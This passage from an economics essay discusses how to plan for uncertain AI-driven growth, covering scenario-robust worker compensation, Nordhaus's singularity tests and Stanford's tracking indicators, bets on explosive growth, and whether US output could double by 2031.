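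The Anthropic Institute scenarios suggest how this could work for AI. Suppose a government wants to keep the total income of cognitive workers at the level it would have reached without AI. By Korinek and colleagues' figures, this would cost about 0.1 percent of GDP in the modest scenario, 1.6 percent in the substantial one and 9 percent in the extreme one. A programme with a fixed budget would be far too large or far too small in at least two of the three scenarios. Payments that rose with workers' measured losses would be about the right size in all three.

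A policy like this is robust only to the scenarios someone thought to include. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which AI spreads as in the substantial scenario, but nearly always replaces workers, creates no new tasks for them and arrives when capital is hard to expand. Compensating cognitive workers would then take 84 percent of the extra GDP, compared with about a fifth in the ordinary substantial scenario. A government might find such compensation politically impossible, even though the policy passed all three original tests.

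### Indicators named in advance

Setting payments that respond to events requires measurable indicators, and so does telling which forecast is coming true. Choosing the indicators beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

Nordhaus proposed six tests for an approaching economic singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20 percent a year. In his model, growth accelerates if computers and software can easily replace other inputs. In one simulation, where capital improves by 10 percent a year and its elasticity of substitution with labour is 1.25, growth takes off after about 70 years. Before that happens, capital's share of income should rise and productivity should grow faster. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of his tests, adds others and updates the results monthly.

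| Test | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, direction unclear |
| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | Positive | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
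| Official statistics miss a growing part of productivity | Negative | Dropped, hard to measure |

Even the two trends that passed Nordhaus's tests were moving so slowly that he put the singularity about a century away or more. In July 2026, the Stanford lab rated six of its twelve indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. It saw no decisive evidence overall.

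The lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate what each indicator would do if nothing had changed. A result in the top 20 percent of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one in the top 5 percent as strong. Chance alone would put about two or three of the twelve indicators past the lower threshold. Six passed it, but the indicators tend to move together. The two rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock, are continuing trends that began long before recent AI. The lab chose to count such continuations as evidence.

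A more direct test measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that eventually goes to owners of capital rather than workers, across the whole supply chain. If the share were 100 percent, machines would be making machines without people. The lab finds that it is flat or falling slightly.

Indicators can fail because the same change can mean different things under different models. Nordhaus counted a falling ratio of capital to output as evidence against a singularity. The Stanford lab dropped this test because machines in an automated economy might each produce much more, which would also lower the ratio. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about how technology changes.

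Even a statistic as familiar as productivity growth can be read in several ways. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports one expert's view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, estimates the year's growth at 1.9 percent, slightly below the long-run average. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* adds that productivity can rise because output grows faster, as in the late 1990s, or because firms use less labour, as in 2009. It finds that the recent figures look more like those of 2009.

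AI Frontiers suggests indicators that could help settle particular disagreements. If Acemoglu is right that AI can do only easy tasks, copywriters' pay should fall while the pay of nurses, teachers and tradespeople holds up. If AI is moving on to harder tasks, pay gaps between occupations should narrow faster than retraining can explain. If regulation is the main obstacle, adoption should level off in fields such as health care. If AI is automating discovery, researchers should produce more patents per dollar, file their first patents sooner and see more clinical trials succeed. In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the sceptics were ahead, but not decisively, and noted that forecasts of explosive growth were never about 2026.

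The test based on pay gaps could be hard to interpret. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, pay falls in office jobs and rises by a third in manual and personal ones, which would narrow many gaps even though AI does no physical work. The tests of adoption and discovery are more informative but slow, because patents and clinical trials take years.

### Bets

To make a bet, both sides must agree on an indicator, a threshold and a date. In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho made bets against three people who think much faster growth is likely enough to bet on. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. That peak must be at least a year old, so an ordinary recovery from a recession doesn't count.

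Moll has staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, and Ho has staked $200,000 against $50,000 from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At these odds, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if it has a 20 percent chance of winning. The bets therefore show that the fast-growth side puts its chance above 20 percent and the other side puts it below, but not by how much.

The odds are also harder to interpret when the event would change what money is worth to the winner. Suppose MacAskill's side thinks a dollar would be worth half as much to them in a booming economy. Winning $4 would then be worth as much to them as winning $2 today, so they should accept the bet only if they put the chance of a boom above a third. The bet's terms adjust for inflation but not for this change in what a dollar is worth to the winner.

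A single threshold also leaves out a great deal. Growth of 14 percent would count as a win for Moll, although it would be almost three times his upper figure of 5 percent. Under the terms, only human beings count in the population, but the terms don't cover what happens if statisticians begin to count AI systems' purchases as consumption, which could raise GDP without any change in production. An arbiter would have to settle that. Another bet, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*, partly avoids this problem. Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if either world output or world energy use exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent in a single year before 2043.

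### Could output double in five years?

Several of these methods apply to the question of whether American output could double in the five years from mid-2026. Moll and Imas recommend thinking about the level of output before its growth rate. Doubling in five years requires average growth of 14.9 percent a year. If growth started at 2 percent and rose by the same number of percentage points each year, it would have to reach about 28 percent in the fifth year.

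Suppose first that people remain as necessary as they are now. If labour earns 60 percent of income and people invest a quarter of output, total factor productivity would have to grow by about 13 percent a year, compared with 0.8 percent in 2025.

At the other extreme, machines can do any job. If buildings and equipment stay as they are today, doubling output takes 2^(1/0.6), or 3.2, times as much labour. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so it would need about 350 million machine workers to double its output. About 38 percent of American jobs are outside the cognitive occupations, so about 130 million of the machines would need robot bodies, or 26 million a year over five years. Carmakers worldwide build roughly 90 million vehicles a year. Production on this scale is physically possible, but nobody yet has a robot that could do all these jobs.

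The Anthropic Institute scenarios lie between these cases. If growth held at its 2030 rate from then on, output would double from its mid-2026 level by about 2055 in the modest scenario, 2040 in the substantial one and spring 2032 in the extreme one. Even in the extreme scenario, output would double most of a year after the deadline, because growth takes time to build up.

The bet gives a rough check on the probability of a doubling by mid-2031. To win, the fast-growth side needs about one year of growth close to 15 percent, while a doubling would require several such years in a row. Anyone who gives the fast-growth side a 20 percent chance of winning should therefore give the doubling a lower one.

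The projected effect of AI on GDP depends most on how quickly AI takes over work and how much cheaper it makes that work, and less on the supply of capital. Under the substantial scenario's assumptions about AI, GDP in 2030 is at most 10 percent higher than without AI, however plentiful capital is. Under the extreme scenario's assumptions, it is at least 21 percent higher, even when capital is hard to expand.

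Korinek and colleagues' starting figures imply that AI performed about 1.4 percent of American work in mid-2026. That share would have to double every nine or ten months to reach the extreme scenario's 30 percent by the start of 2030.
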